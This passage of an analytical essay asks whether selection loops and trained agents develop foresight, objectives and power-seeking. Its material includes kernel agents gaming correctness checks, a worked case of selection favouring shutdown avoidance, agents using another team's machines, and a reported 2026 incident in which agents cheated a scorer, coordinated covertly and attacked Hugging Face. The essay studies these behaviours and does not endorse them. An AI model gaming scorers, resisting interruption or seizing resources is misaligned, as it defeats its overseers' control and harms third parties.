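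Researchers now check these kernels before comparing their own with them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) took the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 problems from Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels, used a language model to look for signs of gaming, and accepted only kernels with no issues or minor ones. *KernelFoundry* (2026) reports new measurements of some of the same system's kernels, often with smaller speed-ups than first reported. A smaller speed-up doesn't prove gaming, because the result also depends on the software and the timing method. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) reports that a given kernel's measured speed-up varied between evaluation methods, although the overall pattern stayed the same.

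Exploiting a scorer is different from seeking power. A kernel that avoids a correctness check gets a higher score, but it gains nothing that would be useful for other purposes. One test is whether the behaviour would still help if the system had a different objective.

| Behaviour | What it gains | Useful for other objectives? |
|---|---|---|
| A kernel avoids the correctness check | A higher score | Only where the same flawed check applies |
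| A hider locks away a ramp | Control of an object that both teams can use | Yes, within the game |
| A scheduler uses another team's machines | Computing capacity | Yes |

A program that could set its own score to any number would be harder to classify. That ability would be useful for every objective the scorer might measure, but the program would have no more machines than before. The exploits that researchers have found are therefore good evidence that selection can find unintended ways to get a high score, but much weaker evidence that it will find ways to gain power. Whether it does depends on what the candidates can reach and what the scorer rewards.

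### When blind selection can find a way to gain resources

For selection to favour a strategy, some candidate must first carry it out. Suppose a scheduler needs four changes to its code before it can use another team's machines, and each change appears in one candidate in 100, independently of the others. If the score rises only when all four are present, and the loop keeps none of them before that, the chance that a given candidate has the full set is

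$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^4 = \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}$$

so the loop needs about 100 million candidates on average. If each change raises the score by itself and the loop keeps it, the loop needs about 100 candidates for each change, or 400 in total. At an hour per candidate, 400 candidates take about 17 days, while 100 million take more than 11,000 years. Even with 1,000 test clusters running at once, the second search would take more than 11 years.

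If $k$ changes each have probability $p$, the loop needs about $1/p^k$ candidates when the changes raise the score only together, and about $k/p$ when each raises it separately. Many real cases fall in between. With four changes and $p = 1/100$, if the first two raise the score separately but the last two do so only together, the loop needs about $100 + 100 + 10{,}000 = 10{,}200$ candidates, nearly all of them for the last pair. The longest stretch without a higher score therefore matters more than the total number of changes. Loops that keep a variety of lower-scoring programs, as AlphaEvolve does, can cross such a stretch more easily than these figures suggest.

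FunSearch used about a million samples for its cap sets, which would give it roughly a 1% chance of finding a combination that turns up once in 100 million samples. AlphaEvolve uses thousands. The hide-and-seek players had hundreds of millions of games, but they didn't have to find a whole strategy at once, because even a crude shelter helped against seekers who couldn't get past it.

The strategy must also raise the candidate's score within the trial. Suppose a candidate has the same figures as the planning scheduler: 1,000 jobs an hour normally, 1,500 with the other team's machines, and none while it is getting hold of them. In a one-hour trial, a delay of $t$ minutes leaves it with $25(60 - t)$ finished jobs, which is more than 1,000 only if $t$ is less than 20. A scheduler that needs half an hour finishes 750 jobs, so the loop drops it, even if the machines would have been useful for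 years.

Likewise, the loop can't select for resisting the engineer when she switches everything off the next morning, because every trial has ended by then. But suppose she interrupts each trial for ten minutes to check that schedulers restart cleanly. A scheduler that stops when interrupted finishes about 833 jobs, while one that keeps running finishes 1,000. Unless the scorer penalises the second one, the loop will keep it. Selection alone has then produced a simple form of shutdown avoidance, even though nothing in the loop represents what a shutdown is.

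Even small gains in resources are often useful, since one borrowed machine helps a little and two help more. But a half-finished attempt to hide the theft from administrators probably doesn't help and may attract attention. Blind selection is therefore more likely to produce ways of taking resources openly than ways of deceiving the people in charge. A simple precaution is to keep the test cluster disconnected from other machines, since no edit can then make a candidate use them and the chance of this strategy arising is zero.

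A planner with a correct model of the network needs no previous success, because it can work out all four steps before taking the first. Its model doesn't have to be perfect. If it has a 90% chance of being right about each step, the whole plan works on the first attempt about 66% of the time. The planner also leaves no partial versions in a store, where the engineer might have noticed them.

Turner and colleagues make a related point about power with an imaginary problem that has an astronomical number of actions. Going left gives a choice of two final states, both easy to reach. Going right gives a choice of three, but only one action leads to the first, only one to the second, and all the others to the third. If rewards are random between 0 and 1, an agent that knows all this has more power on the right (3/4) than on the left (2/3). An agent that learns by random trial will almost certainly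 never find the two special actions, so its power on the right is effectively only 1/2, and it does better on the left.

All these calculations depend on how candidates are generated, and language models don't generate edits at random. If a model included each of the four changes independently half the time, the loop would need only 16 candidates on average. The model might do this because it predicts that the changes would work together, or because it has seen similar code many times. Either way, the strategy would come mostly from the proposer rather than from selection, and testing only the other parts of the loop would not reveal this.

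### Selection that produces planners

Selection can also produce power-seeking indirectly, by producing something that plans. Natural selection has no foresight, but it produced humans, who can plan. A person can hear about a new way to make money in the morning and try it in the afternoon, although none of her ancestors did anything similar. Such strategies didn't each have to evolve separately, because natural selection had produced brains that could find them.

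A search loop could do the same if planning paid off in its trials. Suppose the engineer tests each candidate on a different cluster, with different machines and a different mix of jobs. A fixed trick that suits one cluster may fail on the next, but a scheduler that models its cluster and compares plans could do well on all of them. Hubinger and colleagues describe the same pressure towards internal search when tasks vary. The search loop might also work step by step, because a scheduler that predicts job lengths slightly better can already finish a few more jobs.

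Once the loop has produced such a planner, the figure of 100 million candidates no longer applies. The evolved scheduler may be able to work out how to use another team's machines on its first night in service. The length of the trials also no longer reliably limits how far ahead the scheduler plans. A planner that maximizes the jobs finished within the hour and one that maximizes the jobs finished this year could get the same score in a one-hour trial, if neither has a chance there to give up jobs now for more later. Selection would then not favor the first, although only the second would spend half a day getting more machines.

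Turner and Tadepalli speculate that a highly capable trained agent may optimise goals of its own over a model of its environment, and that different reward functions would lead to different internal goals. If so, they expect most reward functions to produce agents that tend to seek power. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they proved and needs a detailed argument of its own. He is right about the proof, but the first part of the speculation may not need much defence. Humans are an example of selection producing planners, and a loop that evolved chess programs would very probably produce another. It is harder to show that selection would produce a planner whose model includes power and whose goals power would serve.

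Whether selection can produce power-seeking depends heavily on what the loop is allowed to change. Google's scheduling formula has two inputs and a handful of terms, so selection among formulas of that size could not produce a model of the people who run the data centre. A loop that evolves whole files of code can produce more complex results, and so can neural network training, which selects among settings of billions of weights. An inspector who finds no foresight in the selection process therefore still has to test what the process has produced.

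## Foresight in systems with no written objective

Inspectors can read the source code of a program that a search loop evolved, but they have to look for foresight in a trained neural network by other means. Researchers have done this in unusual detail with networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

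The networks use a design called DRC, which Guez and others introduced in 2019. Engineers trained them by a model-free method, with no built-in world model or search procedure. Each network keeps a set of numbers in memory for every square of the board and updates them several times before each move. At Sokoban, DRC networks match or beat programs built to plan, such as MuZero, and they solve more levels if they get extra time before the first move. That looks like planning, but complicated rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

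### Finding a plan inside a network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning. The network must form plans, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence its moves. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict whether a box would later leave a given square and, if so, in which direction. A probe that read only the network's memory for that square did far better than one that read the board.

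Together, the answers for all the squares make a map of arrows from boxes to targets. In some levels, the arrows first followed an obvious route that wouldn't work and then changed to a longer one that would. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait five steps before moving, the arrows became better predictions of its later moves during the wait.

Such a map could predict the moves without influencing them, so Bush and colleagues changed it. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short one. They altered its memory so that, according to the probes, it would never use the short route and would start along the long one. When the routes were for the player, the network took the long route and still solved the level in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they altered. Random changes of similar size achieved this about 30% of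 the time. Getting the network to push a box along the long route worked less often, in 56% to 81% of attempts, against 4% to 32% for random changes.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues had already found a plan inside another DRC network (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024). The plan predicted the network's moves about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute.

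Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later worked out much of how the same network's weights build a plan, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Suppose a box is several squares to the left of a target. Some weights respond to the box by marking "right" beside it, and others respond to the target by marking "right" on the squares leading up to it. Other weights extend these marks one square at a time until the two stretches meet. If a path runs into a wall, negative values spread back along the path and erase it. If two routes survive, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

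Extending a "right" mark by one square amounts to predicting where a box will be after a push to the right, so Taufeeque and colleagues describe these weights as part of a learned model of how moves change the board. They found that 59 of the network's 96 memory channels held parts of paths. Erasing what those channels carried from one step to the next cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Multiplying the extending weights by 1.4 let a network trained only on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level.

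This is good evidence of foresight in a network that nobody built to plan. It also shows that a model-free training method can produce a network that predicts when it acts. It is less clear how far the finding extends. A DRC network's memory has the same layout as the board, which makes a plan easier to find. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different type of network, and in a DRC network that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but they say nobody yet knows whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

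### Does the Sokoban network contain its objective?

Taufeeque and colleagues think they have also found an objective. They compare the marks on the board to a value function because targets send positive values along a path, obstacles send negative ones, and the strongest path determines the move. They therefore call the network a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

The learned values differ from the reward used in training. Each step reduced the network's reward by 0.1, so a long path should be worth less than a short one, but the marks don't reflect length at all. The network usually takes the shorter path only because that path connects a box to a target sooner and then suppresses the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two paths.

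Under the readings of "explicit" discussed earlier, the network has something like a score for moves, and that score causes its choices. The evidence for redirection is weaker. The interventions changed the network's next move or its route, but none of them gave it a different aim, and in Bush and colleagues' experiment an intervention counted as a success only if the network still put every box on a target. A better test would be to alter the weights that respond to targets so that they respond to something else, for example the left-hand wall. If the network then pushed its boxes against that wall, the experimenters would have found a part that holds the objective and changed that objective.

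The dispute about whether a system can plan without an explicit objective is therefore still open, but it is more specific now that people who insist the objective must be in the weights can point to particular ones. In 2019, someone could have read all the training code and every weight of a DRC network without finding either the plan or the objective.

### What broad competence implies

Examining a network's internals takes a lot of work, so it would help if behaviour alone could show that a system has a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind. The agent in the proof receives a goal and a record of what has happened so far, then picks an action. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps is the goal's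 depth.

Let $n$ be the greatest depth the agent can handle. For every goal up to that depth, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, then anyone who can question the agent about enough goals can compute an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

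When $P = 0.5$ and an agent does as well as possible on goals of depth 101, the error is at most about 0.07. The same bound holds for an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one on goals of depth 201. So even a system that often fails at very long tasks must encode an accurate model.

The proof offers the agent a kind of bet. Suppose restarting a faulty machine works 70% of the time, and an experimenter wants to recover that number from an agent that manages the cluster. She gives the agent a goal it can satisfy in either of two ways: restart the machine ten times with at most $r$ successes, or do so with more than $r$. The two options are set up so that the agent's actions reveal which one it is pursuing. If $r$ is 6, the agent should choose "more than 6", which has a 65% chance. If $r$ is 7, it should choose "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. From the switch between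 6 and 7, she can infer that the typical number of successes is 7 out of 10.

The result doesn't hold for agents that only pursue goals they can reach in a single step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely it is, and Richens and colleagues prove that nothing useful about the probabilities can be learned from its choices. They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

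Richens and colleagues assume a finite number of states, fixed probabilities, and an agent that sees the whole state and never acts at random. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. This matters a great deal for power-seeking, because an agent that someone has permanently switched off can't return to any earlier state. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover environments with a permanent shutdown, so it can't establish that a competent agent must model such a shutdown.

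Later papers have explored these limits. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues for a version of the result in which the agent doesn't see everything. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) points out that real agents tend to be nearly optimal only at certain critical steps. It proves that the same behaviour can then fit several models of the environment, so an observer can't recover all of the true one.

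Richens and colleagues also note that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Even a lookup table, if it were large enough, would contain a recoverable world model in this sense. The causal experiments on Sokoban networks are therefore more direct evidence of foresight.

### Where the objective comes from

In this theorem the experimenter supplies the goal each time. People do much the same with a language-model agent, which is a language model that uses tools over many steps to carry out a task. Suppose the engineer replaces her scheduler with such an agent and writes, "Finish as many jobs per hour as you can, using only our own machines." None of the agent's code counts jobs, so its objective must come from somewhere else.

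One possible source is the sentence she wrote, and another is the agent's training history. In the Sokoban case, training is the only source, because nobody tells the network what to do with the boxes. Carlsmith describes how training can leave a system with aims its designers never intended. A model trained to be harmless might interpret this as preventing harm even in the distant future. Or if power was often useful to a system during training, the system might come to value power for its own sake.

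The agent might also act on a guess about how someone is grading it. Training on thousands of scored tasks could favour a system that works out what each scorer measures. If the engineer's agent finds a script that counts the lines marked "finished" in a log file, it might aim to produce those lines whether or not the jobs are done. *Trilemma* (2026) looks for related reasoning in language-model agents by labelling passages where an agent treats its situation as a test, mentions a designer or grader, or considers what someone is measuring. It also separates remarks about what a grader wants from those about how a simulation works, such as when the simulation will next check the state of things.

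The engineer could tell these sources apart by changing one thing at a time. She could ask for short waits instead of more jobs, or keep the sentence the same and change what the script counts.

| Source of the objective | New sentence, same script | Same sentence, new script |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | It shortens waits | It carries on finishing jobs |
| Training history | It carries on as before | It carries on as before |
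| A guess about grading | It still adds "finished" lines to the log | It aims at whatever the new script counts |

A real agent would probably mix the two. It might follow the sentence on most nights and the script on nights when jobs are hard to finish.

### Is an objective in a prompt explicit?

The engineer's sentence has some of the advantages of a line of scorer code. She can read it, and if she changes it to ask for something else, the agent will usually do the new task about as competently. That makes a prompted agent even easier to redirect than the scheduler loop, which has to rescore everything in its store.

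But the sentence doesn't compute a score, and it leaves a lot undecided. The agent may have to work out whether a machine borrowed from another team counts as one of "our own machines", or whether a job that ends with an error counts as finished. The answers depend on the model's weights, which the engineer can't read. Evaluators face the same problem. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test that gives agents an objective and a limit on what they may touch, uses another language model with its own written guidance to decide whether an agent has crossed the limit, partly because a mechanical check can't settle ambiguous cases. By contrast, the goals in Richens and colleagues' theorem are logical formulas that a sequence of events either satisfies or doesn't.

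The greater difficulty is that an agent may not act on its prompt. The scoring line in the scheduler loop determines what the loop keeps, but a language-model agent's prompt is one influence among several, and the agent can repeat it accurately while aiming at the log file. It is therefore best to treat a prompt as an explicit objective only when experiments like those in the table show that it guides the agent's choices. Otherwise, it is an explicit request, and an inspector who records it as the objective has recorded what the engineer wanted.

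### Goals that undo one another

An agent with several sources of objectives may also work against itself. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that accounts of agency often overlook this. He criticizes accounts that define an agent by the representations really present inside it, such as those of goals and the means to reach them. Both tests of agency are of this kind.

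Dennett instead attributes goals on the basis of behaviour, which works only if the behaviour forms a fairly coherent pattern. An account based on internal representations allows for incoherence, since a system could represent two goals, calculate the best way to reach each, and repeatedly undo its progress towards one by pursuing the other.

Suppose the engineer's agent weighs finishing jobs against saving electricity. At noon, it treats a kilowatt-hour as worth 10 jobs, so it switches on a machine that will finish 100 jobs for 5 kilowatt-hours. At one o'clock, before the machine has finished anything, it treats a kilowatt-hour as worth 30 jobs and switches the machine off. Each decision correctly applies the choice rule for foresight to the agent's values at that moment, but if the agent goes on like this all day, it will achieve very little.

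Shea gives the example of someone at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of friends. To make progress on either aim, the person has to trade them off in a reasonably stable way. Shea proposes that mechanisms for coherence are one dimension along which a system can be more or less of an agent. He doesn't require perfect consistency, since humans are often incoherent too. He adds that a system needs these mechanisms more as it gets better at pursuing goals, because it then has more ways to undermine itself.

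The Sokoban network has a small mechanism of this kind. When two routes for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When Taufeeque and colleagues deleted the connections responsible, both routes stayed active. The network also stores plans for the next few moves separately from later plans, so two boxes can cross the same square at different times without their paths interfering. These mechanisms coordinate plans for a single aim, which is easier than balancing different aims.

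Shea's requirement is a persuasive addition to the foresight test, at least for long plans. An agent that changes its priorities every hour probably won't spend a week gaining control of a data centre. But it could still do serious damage in one hour, and engineers have good reason to make agents more coherent, because coherent agents are more useful.

### Carlsmith's later conditions

Carlsmith later included a similar requirement in his conditions for the kind of power-seeking that worries him. Four of these conditions concern agency. The system must be able to plan, its planning must drive its behaviour in the case at hand, and it must be coherent enough to carry out the plan it has chosen. Its search must also include plans for "going rogue", his term for seeking power in ways that people didn't intend.

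The distinction between being able to plan and acting because of a plan matters most for language models, which can write out a plan without acting on it. Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet the conditions on planning and coherence, at least in weak forms. He finds it harder to judge whether their search includes rogue plans. As in his electrical grid example, he is wary of relying on a system to keep overlooking a plan it would choose if it noticed it.

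He adds two conditions on motivation. The system must care about outcomes in the world, and it must care about them for long enough to get and use the power. The last condition is that seeking power must look better overall than the system's best alternative. This depends on how satisfied the system is with the alternative, how much it wants what the power would bring, how likely it is to succeed, how much it dislikes failing, and how much it objects to what it would have to do along the way.

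Put into rough numbers, the engineer's agent might expect to finish 1,000 jobs if it keeps to its own machines and 1,500 if it gets away with using another team's. If someone catches it, it will finish none. Breaking the rule is then worthwhile only if its chance of success, $p$, satisfies

$$1500\,p > 1000$$

which means that $p$ has to be more than about 67%. If the agent also dislikes using other people's machines as much as it would dislike losing 300 jobs, it needs a chance of more than about 87%. Better security would lower the chance, and better training might strengthen the dislike. Carlsmith argues that people working on AI safety have concentrated too much on extreme versions of one or the other, when a moderate amount of both is how societies prevent most crime.

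*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, which contains an earlier version of these conditions, illustrates how a second motive can outweigh power. Suppose you want to spend next week with your family and also to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would let you keep checking that the paperclip exists, but it would mean a month away from home. You would stay with your family, even if you had no moral objection to taking over. This depends on how long taking over takes, and you might do both if it took no effort.

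### Agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the attack seemed to be driven mainly by an interest in how the scorer of the agents' test worked. It also reports that the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats.

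The scorer was written in code, but it was not part of the agents. If they had to find out how it worked, they didn't already contain it. They may have had an internal objective such as "get a high score", but the incident doesn't show whether they did. An inspector who had read the scorer beforehand would have known what the test rewarded but would still have had little reason to expect an attack on an outside company.

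The evidence for foresight is stronger, though it isn't proof. Days of coordinated work on a scorer look like a plan, especially if most of that work brought no reward until the end. But earlier training may have rewarded agents many times for probing scorers, so they might have been repeating a habit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to examine, among other questions, whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs. Researchers could adapt the devaluation test by telling some agents, before they start, that nobody will use their scores. Agents that believed this and still targeted the scorer would probably be acting from habit.

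The agents' own records can't establish whether the agents acted with foresight. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, and even a genuine transcript may leave out what caused an action.

The incident is relevant to Carlsmith's conditions. The Sokoban network is a useful comparison because researchers understand much better how it works, and its actions have much smaller consequences.

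| Condition | Sokoban network | Agents in the July incident |
|---|---|---|
| Able to plan | Yes, on the board | Very probably |
| Planning drives behaviour | Yes, by direct intervention | Likely, but nobody has shown it by intervention |
| Carries plans out | Yes, within a level | Yes, over several days |
| Considers harmful options | No, only moves in the game | Yes |
| Cares about outcomes for long enough | Only within a level | Long enough for this attack |

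Breaking into another company's computers is a way of gaining power in Carlsmith's sense, even if the agents wanted access only for a score. That fits his argument, in which power is a means to something else. The break-in doesn't show that the agents would have tried to keep the access after the test, or that they wanted anything beyond the score.

At least one agent refused to take part. In a passage quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, it described another agent's actions as malicious. It had evidently recognised a harmful option, so it met that condition as fully as the agents that joined in. It may have refused because it objected more strongly to the attack, thought the attack less likely to succeed, or read the messages in a different order. Searching for a written objective or testing for foresight would not have distinguished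 it from the other 1,200 agents beforehand.
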